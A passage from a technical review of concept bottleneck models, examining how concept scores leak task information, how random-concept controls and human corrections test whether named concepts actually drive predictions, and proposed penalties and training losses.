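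Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a classifier given the true concept labels could only guess, and would be right about 50% of the time. They trained the concept network first, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict parity from the concept network's two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time.

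This is how the scores came to be useful:

1. The concept network learns to answer no for every image. But it outputs a probability, and the probability is not exactly the same for every image.
2. The probability depends on how far the image lies from the boundary where the network would switch to yes. An image that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher score than one that looks nothing like it.
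3. The scores therefore put the images in order along some direction. Mahinpei and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between the "is a 4" activation and the direction along which the images vary most. For "is a 5" it was −0.67.
4. Odd and even digits tend to lie in different places along this direction. A classifier that received only an image's position on it was right 86% of the time.
5. The second network learns which ranges of the scores go with odd digits and which with even ones.

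*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler case. Points fall into four clusters centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters, so its true values are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The right answers are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the concept is useless for predicting them. If the network's concept score is the height squashed into the range from 0 to 1, the cluster centres score 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and a classifier with three thresholds can get every cluster right. The leakage is a full bit, even though the concept score was trained without the answers. In the actual experiment, the points were scattered around the centres, and graded scores gave 86% accuracy.

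### What rounding to 0 or 1 changes

Rounding the scores removes the extra information in both cases. The four clusters' scores return to 0, 0, 1 and 1, and Lockhart and colleagues measured 50% accuracy. They also repeated the parity test with 3s and 4s as the missing digits, and got 67% accuracy from graded scores and 50.5% from rounded ones. When they put the 3s and 4s back, rounded scores gave 60%. That is about the accuracy expected from the two labels alone, since they determine the parity of a fifth of the digits and the rest must be guessed.

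But rounding also discards correct information about uncertainty. In another of their datasets, the points whose answer is 0 lie where the concept can't be determined. A score near 0.5 therefore correctly expresses uncertainty about the concept and also strongly indicates that the answer is 0. Graded scores reached 99.7% on this dataset, and rounded scores reached 52%. The formula I(y; ĉ | c) counts the whole difference as leakage, which seems wrong, because a network that reports a probability should output 0.5 when the input doesn't determine the concept.

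Lockhart and colleagues recovered most of this accuracy without reintroducing the leak. They ran the concept network repeatedly with some of its neurons randomly switched off, rounded each output to 0 or 1, and averaged the results. The rounded outputs nearly always agree when a concept is clear, but are a mixture of 0s and 1s when it is undecidable. This raised accuracy on the doubtful dataset to 95% and left accuracy on the parity task at 50%.

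Mahinpei and colleagues regard hard values as only a partial fix for leakage, because a long list of them can still identify an input quite precisely. When they gave a classifier 100 arbitrary yes-or-no concepts, it predicted the parity of four kinds of digit with 78% accuracy from the hard values and 92% from graded ones. Whether the 78% involves leakage depends on the definition. Under the formula, a hard value that matches its label leaks nothing, because ĉ equals c. The result is better described as showing that correct labels for meaningless concepts can still be informative.

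Joint training makes the problem worse when the concept list is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the task was to predict whether at least two were true. They gave one model labels for only two of the concepts. The true values of those two determine the answer only when they agree, so no classifier that uses them alone can exceed 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept scores also helped predict the missing concept, ranking a case where that concept was true above a case where it was false about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for an uncontaminated score. The researchers added an unlabelled slot to capture the missing concept, but it didn't do so reliably.

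### Correct scores from the wrong part of the picture

A score can also be accurate while depending on the wrong parts of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues took bird photographs for which the models had predicted the concept correctly and made saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel influences a score. The score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, not just the wing, and for "leg color" none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg. They found this in independently trained models as well as jointly trained ones, so training on the final task can't be the only cause.

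The labels probably explain this. In this version of CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 bird photographs, every training image of a species has the same 112 concept labels. A network that recognises a species by its head can therefore produce the right leg colour without using the leg. It would presumably get the colour wrong for a bird whose legs are unusual for its species, a case where a user would particularly want the score to be right.

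Leakage is a separate fault. Whether the network computes a leg-colour score from the head or the leg, the score could contain only leg colour or could also leak other information. The evidence here is also weaker than for the parity experiment, because it comes from a handful of images and from methods that Margeloiu and colleagues suspect may be unsuitable.

They found stronger signs of trouble in how the models combined the concepts. They compared each concept's importance for the bird species in their models with its importance in a classifier trained on the true labels. Agreement, measured as a share of variance, was 47% when they trained the concept network first and 24% when they trained everything jointly.

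### Models with equal accuracy and different leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a separate score for each form of leakage. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of a concept is

CTL = [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y),

with negative values set to zero. For the 16 photographs, the score removes 0.41 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the answer and the label removes 0.31, so CTL is 0.12. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same kind of comparison for two concepts. It takes the mutual information between their scores, scaled by the uncertainty in each, and subtracts the corresponding figure for their true labels. For a whole model, both scores are averages.

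CTL can detect some surplus that the formula of Ragkousis and Parbhoo can't. In one artificial task, the answer is yes if either of two concepts is true. The true labels determine the answer completely, so H(y | c) is zero and no uncertainty remains for the scores to reduce. But when Parisini and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 0.01, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the answers than like the concept. CTL detects this mismatch, which would mislead a user who read the scores as a guide to that concept. CTL has the opposite limitation, because it takes concepts one at a time and so would miss surplus that emerges only when two scores are combined.

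The strongest evidence for the new scores comes from pairs of models that can't be distinguished by the usual tests. Parisini and colleagues used three synthetic datasets, one tabular and two of simple shapes. In the table below, λ is the weight on the concept loss, and a "raw" model passes on the number before it is squashed into a probability. The last column is the accuracy of a final classifier trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own final classifier, when both receive the true concepts. A large value means the model's classifier relied on something the true concept labels don't contain.

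| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Loss on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probability, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | raw, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | raw, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | raw, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | probability, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | probability, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

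Both 3dshapes models predict every concept and every answer correctly, but the accuracy of one falls by 67 percentage points when it is given the correct concepts. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs.

Parisini and colleagues then trained many models in eight settings, including CUB and HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion photographs with 18 concepts. The correlation between CTL and the loss on true concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, uses small networks trained to predict each concept from the other concepts' scores. Its correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the score itself was well above zero even for models with hard values, which shouldn't leak. Parisini and colleagues claim that both new scores systematically outperform the older one, but their figures support this only for CTL. In three of the eight settings, the older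 score did slightly better than ICL. The lowest CTL correlation, 0.49, was for the skin lesions, where CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models.

The experiments also identify what makes leakage worse:

- A low weight on the concept loss increases it. Raising the weight helps, but leakage never reached zero, and above a weight of about 10 the models began to fail at the task or to leak more.
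- Raw numbers leak more than probabilities, because they have more room for surplus.
- Missing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- A final classifier that is too simple increased it in 7 of 9. If the answer depends on a product of two concepts and the last layer is linear, the network can only do the multiplication earlier, inside the scores.

Concept embedding models, which give each concept a vector instead of a single number, don't follow the first of these patterns. A stronger concept loss made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the others. Each concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects whichever is true. On the TabularToy and CUB datasets, Parisini and colleagues also found that models trained with such corrections had learned to put more information about the answer into the true vector. Such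 a model can respond well to corrections partly because of this leakage.

### Penalising the surplus

Almudévar and colleagues argue that standard training never creates a bottleneck, because the concept loss does not penalize surplus information. They therefore add a penalty. Ideally, it would be I(ĉ; x | c), the information that the number ĉ contains about the input x beyond its label c. If this is zero, two photographs with the same label give the same distribution of values for ĉ, so nobody can tell them apart from ĉ alone.

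For a yes-or-no concept, the target value is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. Suppose the value for black wings is 3.5 when the bird is on water and 2.5 when it is on land. The penalty is the same for both, and training moves both towards 3, which removes the difference that revealed the water. The network also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value, so any small differences that remain are hard to use.

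To test it, they withheld some known properties of the images from the concept list and measured how much more the concept representations revealed about those properties than the true concepts did. The surplus in the table is the percentage of uncertainty about the withheld properties that the representation removed. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of simple objects. The other datasets contain photographs of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), birds (CUB) and animals (AwA2).

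| Dataset | Surplus, ordinary network | Surplus, concept bottleneck | Surplus, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, concept bottleneck | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

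The first two columns support the central argument. On the three sets of photographs, naming the concepts removed almost none of the surplus information in an ordinary network. Concept bottlenecks even kept information that was irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, they reduced uncertainty about the scene's orientation by 20.6%.

The penalty removes the surplus entirely on the simple pictures, and the collapse in accuracy shows how little the named concepts had contributed there. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty reduced the surplus only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult when images vary a lot.

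A low surplus figure can also mislead. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the surplus fell to 2.5% while task accuracy stayed at 100%. The task was to name the object's shape, and the withheld properties were the colours of the floor and wall, so the network may have discarded the colours and kept the shape.

Other groups have built similar penalties. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses CTL as a training loss, and also penalises scores that contain less information about the answer than their labels do. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits the information that flows from input to concepts, and reports that its method leaks the least of those it compares, even after a large fraction of the concepts is removed. That result relies on the Oracle Impurity Score and the related Niche Impurity Score, which Parisini and colleagues found to be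 high for hard models and apparently lower where leakage is worse. By contrast, Almudévar and colleagues found that the Oracle Impurity Score ranked their models in much the same order as the surplus did, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.90.

### Contents and use

All of these measures use the annotated label as the ground truth for the concept, but the annotations are often poor. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models, 72 of which used CUB, a bird dataset whose concept labels include annotators' errors and missing values. If an annotator marks a black wing as brown, a network that represents the wing as black can carry more information about the species than the label does, and a leakage score would count that extra information as leakage.

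A variable that leaks can still contain the content its label describes. On CUB, ordinary concept bottlenecks predicted the concepts with 96.3% accuracy, slightly better than the 95.8% of the models with the strongest penalty. Partly because of this, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts some surplus information.

A clean variable may also have no effect on the output. One of the toy network's rules gave the hard value of c no weight, and real designs can behave similarly. Skirzyński and colleagues tested an energy-based concept bottleneck model, which scores how well concepts and answers fit together. The model predicts the answer from the image, and switches to using its concept predictions only after somebody corrects a concept. Before a correction, the contents of its concept scores don't explain its answers, whether or not the scores are clean.

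The knee x-ray models of Margeloiu and colleagues more directly separate what the scores contain from how the classifier uses them. Their sequential and independent models share one concept network, so their scores are identical and contain the same surplus information. Only the sequential model's final classifier learned from those scores. With one concept at a time, the sequential model had the lower error for all ten concepts, though the gap ranged from clear (0.56 against 0.64 for the second concept) to slight (0.67 against 0.68 for the ninth). Some of that advantage may come from adjusting to the concept network's mistakes rather than from leakage. Either way, measuring the scores could not have revealed the difference, because the models differ only in the classifier that uses them.

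## Replacing the ontology with a meaningless one

If a network identifies birds by wing colour and beak shape, replacing those concepts with meaningless ones should make it less accurate. A random-concept control tests this. The experimenter swaps the named concepts for random directions in the hidden state or for unrelated words, keeps the architecture and the number of concept scores the same, and retrains the final classifier. If accuracy does not fall, the original model's accuracy is no evidence that it relies on the content of the named concepts.

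Random directions are a more severe replacement than random words. A random direction has no meaning, whereas a random phrase such as "river bright stone" is scored by the same procedure as the real concept names. That procedure usually uses a model trained on images and captions, so the phrase's score may still depend on something visible in the picture.

### Random directions in frozen networks

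Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random directions on four image datasets: CUB (birds), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of everyday things), and Elements (drawn objects such as a red striped square). For each dataset, they froze a trained network and generated a matrix of random numbers, using each row, scaled to length one, as a "concept". They trained only the final classifier, a single linear layer with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.

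On all four datasets, accuracy rose with the number of random scores and approached that of the same network with no bottleneck. The comparison bottlenecks used real concepts from Broden (a collection of images with detailed annotations), a general knowledge graph, or lists written by GPT-3. With the same number of scores, these bottlenecks were only slightly more accurate than those built from random directions.

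They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the frozen network's activations from the random scores. Its error fell steadily as they added scores, as the proof about random projections would suggest. A classifier only needs the parts of the hidden state that separate the classes, so the rebuilding doesn't have to be complete.

### A classifier that can't adapt

Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the evaluation on Elements with a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to the 36 classes, so that the final classifier could not adapt to meaningless scores. Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time. They trained the concept layers on either true labels or labels from automatic systems. Among these systems, CLIP and DINOv3 score how well a picture matches a concept's name, and Grounding DINO detects objects described in a text prompt.

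| Training labels for the concepts | Concept accuracy on task images | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, on task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True, on pictures of several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True, on pictures where at least one object has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True, on pictures that look quite different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
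| True, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, including the one where the fixed rule did barely better than guessing. Concept accuracy is a better guide, but it can be misleadingly high because most concepts are absent from any given picture. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a concept layer that nearly always predicts "absent" gets most labels right. That probably explains Grounding DINO's 85%, since the detector had trouble finding the concepts. Concept accuracy can also be misleadingly low, as in the second row, where the concept directions were almost the same as the correct ones. The scores there probably ranked the pictures well and only the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was wrong.

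### Measuring the concept layer directly

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it has the lowest possible expected error against the true concepts on the actual task's images. Unlike leakage, this definition does not involve the final classifier. When true labels are available, they measure concept accuracy and the cosine similarity between each learned direction and the direction learned from true labels. The cosine is hard to interpret across training methods. The layer trained with 25% random errors predicted 98% of the concepts correctly but had a cosine similarity of only 0.02.

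Designers usually add a bottleneck to a finished network because they have no concept labels for their own images, so a measure that doesn't need them is more useful. One problem such a measure can detect is that "striped" may look different in the images that taught the concept and in the images of the task. The procedure is to train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart from their activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated difference between the sets is

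2(1 − 2ε).

The estimate is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. An error rate of 10% gives 1.6. On Elements, the estimate correlated at above 0.9 with the concept layer's drop in performance on the new images. In a similar comparison between CUB and Broden, the correlation was above 0.85.

The other problem is automatic labels that are wrong in a systematic way. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for a linear concept layer with the usual loss functions, mistakes in the labels do no harm if

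average of (automatic label − true label) × activation = 0

for every concept and every activation. Suppose a labeller sees black wings on every bird that is on water. In the first toy network, it would mislabel photograph C, the pale-winged bird on water, and get the other three right. The activation h2 is 1 for C, so the average over the four photographs is 0.25, and training pulls the "black wings" score towards detecting water. If the labeller made the same mistake on D, which is on land, the two products would cancel for h2.

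To apply this, they measure the size of the label errors and their correlation with the activations, which requires true labels after all. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they conclude that Grounding DINO is the best labeller by this criterion. But its concepts gave 4% accuracy under the fixed rule, compared with 54% and 78% for the other two. The differences in correlation are tiny, so I am inclined to trust the fixed rule.

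A faithful layer doesn't guarantee that the classifier uses only the labelled content. In the first row of the table, the concept layer made no errors, but its trained classifier had a leakage score of 0.56, on a scale where the fixed rule scores zero by definition. Measures of faithfulness can also fail a random-concept control. In *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, Kumar (2026) found that earlier measures did not score explanations built from random concepts lower than real ones.

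### "Bird pizza"

A test with random words exposed a more serious fault in VLG-CBM, a 2024 design meant to limit leakage by basing each prediction on few concepts. A language model lists concepts for each bird species, the detector Grounding DINO searches the photographs for them, and its detections become the training labels. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, replaced every concept with "bird" followed by a random dictionary word, as in "bird pizza". They kept "bird" so that the detector would report at least some matches.

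A concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by its weight for that class, ignoring the sign. The count for a prediction is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions make up at least 95% of the total. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2.6 and 0.4, the largest three make up 96%, so the count is three. The number of contributing concepts is the average of this count over images and classes.

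With nonsense phrases and an average of only 1.5 contributing concepts, VLG-CBM came close to the 76.67% accuracy of the original network on CUB. The cause was the way it collects labels:

1. The language model assigns each concept to particular species. Suppose "bird pizza" belongs to the painted bunting.
2. To save computing time, the detector looks for a concept only in photographs of its assigned species. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and the detector might report "bird pizza" in 20 of the buntings.
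3. The roughly 6,000 training photographs of other species all count as negative examples, because the detector never searched them.
4. The concept layer learns to give a high score to painted buntings and a low score to everything else. "Bird pizza" has become another name for the species.

Limiting the number of concepts can't prevent this, because a single score can contain the whole answer. The same problem occurs with real names, where it is harder to notice. If the phrase had been "red breast", a user would have seen a sensible explanation for a painted bunting, even though the score was detecting the species.

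De Santis and colleagues then had the detector search every photograph for every concept. Accuracy dropped substantially for both real concepts and random words, and again depended on how many concepts contributed. Real concepts did slightly better than random words when few contributed. With five concepts, the corrected model reached 69.12% accuracy, but its concept scores were poor even when judged by the detector's own labels. They ranked a photograph with the concept above one without it only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Scores that weak seem unlikely to support 69% accuracy among 200 species through their named content alone, although unreliable labels from the detector may partly explain the low 62%.

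The same researchers' own design does better. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in the original network, has GPT-4.1 name them and label about 1,000 images for each, and trains a new concept layer on those labels. With five contributing concepts, it was 73.70% accurate, and the scores ranked photographs correctly 90% of the time. Real concepts gave clearly higher accuracy than random words when three to five contributed, but about the same accuracy when ten or more did.

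The length of the concept list helps explain why. The bird network has 512 activations, and the new design uses 278 concepts. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier findings that a linear classifier with no limit on its weights can match the original network once there are about half as many concepts as activations, whatever the concepts mean. They also acknowledge that limiting how many concepts contribute doesn't eliminate leakage, since random words still do much better than chance.

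### A tree of small bottlenecks

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) reports a design in which meaningless concepts are a much poorer substitute for real ones. The design arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own short list of concepts, whereas an ordinary, flat bottleneck uses all the concepts at once. For a picture of a cat, the first branching point separates animals from vehicles, and later ones separate domestic animals from others and cats from dogs and horses. The probability of "cat" is the product of the probabilities along that path, adjusted by a learned factor for each class.

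Both models start from CLIP, which represents pictures and phrases as vectors of the same length, so that a concept's score is the similarity between the picture and the phrase. For the control, Wang and Paschke made phrases by joining one to five words at random from a list of about 500,000. With 60 such phrases on CIFAR-10, the flat model kept 89.20% accuracy and the tree 76.46%. They summarise the comparison in a score called semantic improvement over random concepts:

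improvement = (accuracy with real concepts − accuracy with random concepts) / accuracy with random concepts.

With real concepts, the tree reached 91.59% on CIFAR-10, which is 15.13 percentage points above 76.46%, a relative improvement of 19.8%. The table compares it with LaBo, a flat model that uses concepts written by a language model. UCF101 contains frames from videos of human actions, and TinyImageNet contains small images in 200 categories.

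| Dataset | Concepts | Flat, random | Flat, real | Improvement | Tree, random | Tree, real | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 1.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 3.6% | 62.0% | 72.3% | 16.6% |
| UCF101 | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 6.9% | 72.8% | 84.6% | 16.3% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 24.7% | 47.1% | 65.7% | 39.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 1.6% | 64.9% | 70.8% | 9.1% |

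With real concepts, the tree and the flat model are never more than 1.3 percentage points apart. The tree's larger improvement therefore comes mainly from doing worse with nonsense concepts. This is still useful, because it makes the tree's accuracy better evidence about its concepts. On CUB, the flat model scored 13 points lower with even 400 random concepts than with the real ones, so random concepts aren't always an adequate substitute in an ordinary bottleneck.

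The tree resists nonsense largely because each decision has few scores to work with. Wang and Paschke varied the number of random phrases on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%:

| Random phrases in total | Flat model | Tree with four branching points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 16 | 72.0% | 41.9% |
| 32 | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

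With 64 phrases, the tree has about 16 per branching point and reaches 76.0% accuracy. A flat model with 16 phrases reached 72.0% in one set of runs and 76.9% in another, so the tree seems to offer no protection beyond dividing up the list. With 60 phrases, cutting the tree to a single branching point raised accuracy to 88.4%, and expanding it to nine lowered accuracy to 54.1%. Penalising the weights of a flat model has a similar effect. As Wang and Paschke strengthened the penalty, the flat model's accuracy with 60 random phrases fell from 84.5% to below 40%.

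Accuracy falls much less under these restrictions when the concepts are real. With an average of three concepts per class, the tree was right 90.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, and a flat model with concepts from a knowledge graph was right 84.4% of the time. A random-concept control is therefore most informative when the model has few concepts. With several hundred, real and random concepts may both do well because there are enough scores to rebuild the hidden state.

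Part of the advantage of real concepts comes from selection. Wang and Paschke generate a long list of candidates and keep the ones that best separate the classes, but they apparently drew the random phrases without this selection. When they instead picked the tree's real concepts at random from the candidates in another experiment, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.3%, compared with 92.3% for selected concepts and 76.5% for nonsense. About 11 of the 16 points between nonsense and selected concepts came from selection. On CUB the corresponding figures were 57.5%, 65.8% and 47.1%, and selection accounted for about 8 of 19 points. These shares are approximate because the comparisons combine separate sets of runs. A closer control would use the same method to select phrases from the pool of 30,000 random ones.

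### Why a nonsense model can't convict a real one

The random-concept control compares two separately trained models, one with real concepts and one with nonsense concepts. If the nonsense model is just as accurate, then the concepts' meaning wasn't necessary for that accuracy. The model with real concepts may still use their meaning.

Suppose h1 is 1 for black wings and −1 for pale ones, h2 is 1 for water and −1 for land, and the right answer is yes only for a black-winged bird on water. One model has a "black wings" score equal to h1 and a "water" score equal to h2, and answers yes if their sum is above 1. Another model has the same labels, but its "black wings" score is h1 + h2 and its "water" score is h1 − h2. It can answer yes whenever "black wings" is above 1 and give "water" no weight. Both models are always right. If a user changes the "water" score from 1 to −1 for a black-winged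 bird on water, the first model correctly changes its answer to no, but changing the "water" score in the second model has no effect. We therefore can't infer how the first model works from the second model's success.

The Elements experiment is a real example of this. With a trained classifier, the concept layer trained on true labels from the task images and the one trained on Grounding DINO's labels both reached perfect accuracy. Only the first layer's scores worked with the correct rule. Someone who knew only that a meaningless ontology could also reach high accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either description of a new model.

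A large drop in performance with random concepts doesn't prove that the real ones help because of their meaning, since real phrases can help for other reasons. On UCF101, where the tree did 16.3% better with real concepts than with nonsense, it correctly recognised the weightlifting movement "clean and jerk" partly through the concepts "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the second concept came from the word "clean" in the movement's name. Later on the same path, "weight plates visible on barbell" did match the picture. For a bowling scene, the active concepts included "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards.

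Coherent but irrelevant concepts might help separate these possibilities. Tapli (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck*, uses one set of random words and one set of terms from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. If legal terms did as well as bird descriptions on a bird dataset, the benefit of real phrases over random words would not come from describing birds.

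## Setting state variables by hand and watching the output

An intervention tests a single network, unlike a random-concept control. A researcher sets a state variable to a chosen value while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as the variable's label would lead us to expect. Passing this test is stronger evidence that the variable drives behaviour than high accuracy or a readable score. It isn't conclusive, because a network can respond correctly to a value that a person supplies and still make little use of the value it computes itself.

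### Correcting a concept

Koh and colleagues made interventions the main selling point of concept bottleneck models in 2020. With the knee x-rays, a correction works like this:

1. The first part of the network looks at the x-ray and produces ten scores, one of which indicates a bone spur.
2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is only an artefact of the image.
3. She replaces that score with the correct value and leaves the other nine alone.
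4. The second part of the network computes the arthritis grade again from the edited list.

The experiment used the dataset's annotations in place of the radiologist. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

The bird classifier was harder to correct because its final layer takes raw numbers, which have no natural maximum. Koh and colleagues set a concept's number to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present, and to the 5th if it was absent. They corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour fixed every wing-colour score, and they left a concept unchanged if that part of the bird was not visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of concepts. They call these results optimistic because their labels rest on the assumptions that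 all birds of a species look alike and that experts never misjudge a concept.

Independent bottlenecks, whose final classifier was trained on true concept values, responded best to corrections. They did slightly worse than the other models before any correction, but better once all ten x-ray concepts were correct. Corrections to the x-ray model helped less when its final classifier was a single linear layer instead of a three-layer network, although accuracy before correction was about the same. Koh and colleagues could not explain this.

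An intervention changes a number in the model without changing the patient. If swelling often accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it, correcting the swelling score can still make the predicted arthritis grade more accurate, because swelling is a useful sign.

### What a rising accuracy curve shows

Researchers usually plot accuracy against the share of concepts they have set to their true values. A rising curve shows that the output depends on the variables and that correct values move it towards correct answers on average. This is evidence for both parts of "load-bearing", but only for the values researchers supply, which can differ a lot from those the network produces on its own.

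In the first toy network, correcting the state variable can make the answers worse. The network got all four photographs right by answering yes when the graded score exceeded 0.8. If a user supplies the true wing colours, the scores become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The network now wrongly answers yes for the black-winged bird on land, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 75%, because the corrections erased the information about water that had been hidden in the size of the score. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect in an x-ray model that gave the concept loss very little weight, where the error rose slightly when they replaced the model's scores with the true values.

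Conversely, a curve can rise even though the network normally ignores its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tested an energy-based model that uses its concept predictions only after a correction, so its curve is weak evidence of how it answers without one.

Part of any rise in accuracy comes from the information the person provides. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a minimum standard, that a model should be at least as accurate after a correction as the best possible classifier given only the corrected values. In the toy task, a classifier given only the wing colour can reach 75% by answering no for pale wings and guessing for black ones. The network with the graded score meets this standard exactly after correction, but its accuracy then comes entirely from the corrected value. The rule "yes if 3c + 2·h2 − 4 is above zero"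 stays at 100% because the correction doesn't change h2, which contains the information about water.

### Incomplete lists and benign leakage

Keeping the extra information somewhere that corrections don't reach is the central idea of Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage. The argument begins with the concept list. If C stands for the true concept labels, X for the image and Y for the answer, the information missing from the list is

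I(Y; X | C),

which is how much the image still reveals about the answer when you already know every label. A list is complete when this is close to zero. The toy list, with wing colour as its only concept, lacks 0.5 bits.

Concept lists for real tasks are rarely complete, because nobody can anticipate every property a task will need and annotating each one costs money. This problem doesn't appear in the usual bird dataset, where each species has its own profile of labels, so the 112 concepts are complete by construction. Lists written by language models don't seem to solve the problem. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that networks built on such lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones, and infers that the lists lack something the images contain. That is plausible, although badly predicted concepts could also lower accuracy.

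With an incomplete list, a network can be accurate only if the missing information reaches the output by some other means. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the leakage benign if each concept's representation divides into two parts: an aligned part C̄, which an intervention changes, and a residual R, which it leaves alone. Two conditions must hold:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals together supply what the labels lack.
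- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, all other representations) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | all other labels). What concept i reveals about the answer has to come from its aligned part.

For the toy task, which has one concept, the conditions require 0.5 bits and 0.31 bits. Here is how three possible residuals compare, when the aligned part holds the correct wing colour:

| Contents of the residual | I(Y; R given C), should be 0.5 | I(Y; C̄ given R), should be 0.31 |
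|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.31 |
| water or land | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| water or land, and wing colour | 0.5 | 0 |

With the empty residual, the network cannot distinguish the two black-winged birds. The residual that also holds wing colour makes the aligned part redundant, so the network could answer correctly without responding to corrections. A designer would want the middle residual, but it overshoots the second (localisation) condition. Wing colour is more informative once the bird's location is known, because it then decides the answer for every bird on water. The condition would therefore make more sense as a minimum than as an approximate equality.

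Neither condition guarantees that the network responds to corrections, because the final classifier may still give the aligned part no weight. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges this and treats benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient.

### Training with every concept set to its true value

To make the classifier use the aligned parts, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

task loss + λ_c × concept loss + λ_int × L_int.

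L_int is the ordinary task loss, computed after replacing every concept with its true value. Each training photograph therefore produces two predictions, one from the network's own concept values and one from the true values. Only the final classifier runs twice, and for one large design this added about 10% to the training time. If λ_int grows without limit, the method becomes independent training.

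A short proof links this loss to sufficiency. Suppose an intervention gives the classifier exactly the true labels C and the residual R, and that the classifier is flexible enough to make the best possible prediction from them. Its average surprise is then H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty that remains about the answer. This can be split:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training can't change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data, so it can reduce the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C). Minimising L_int therefore puts the information about Y that C lacks into the residual. In the toy task, the loss is 0.5 bits when the residual is empty and zero when it holds the bird's location.

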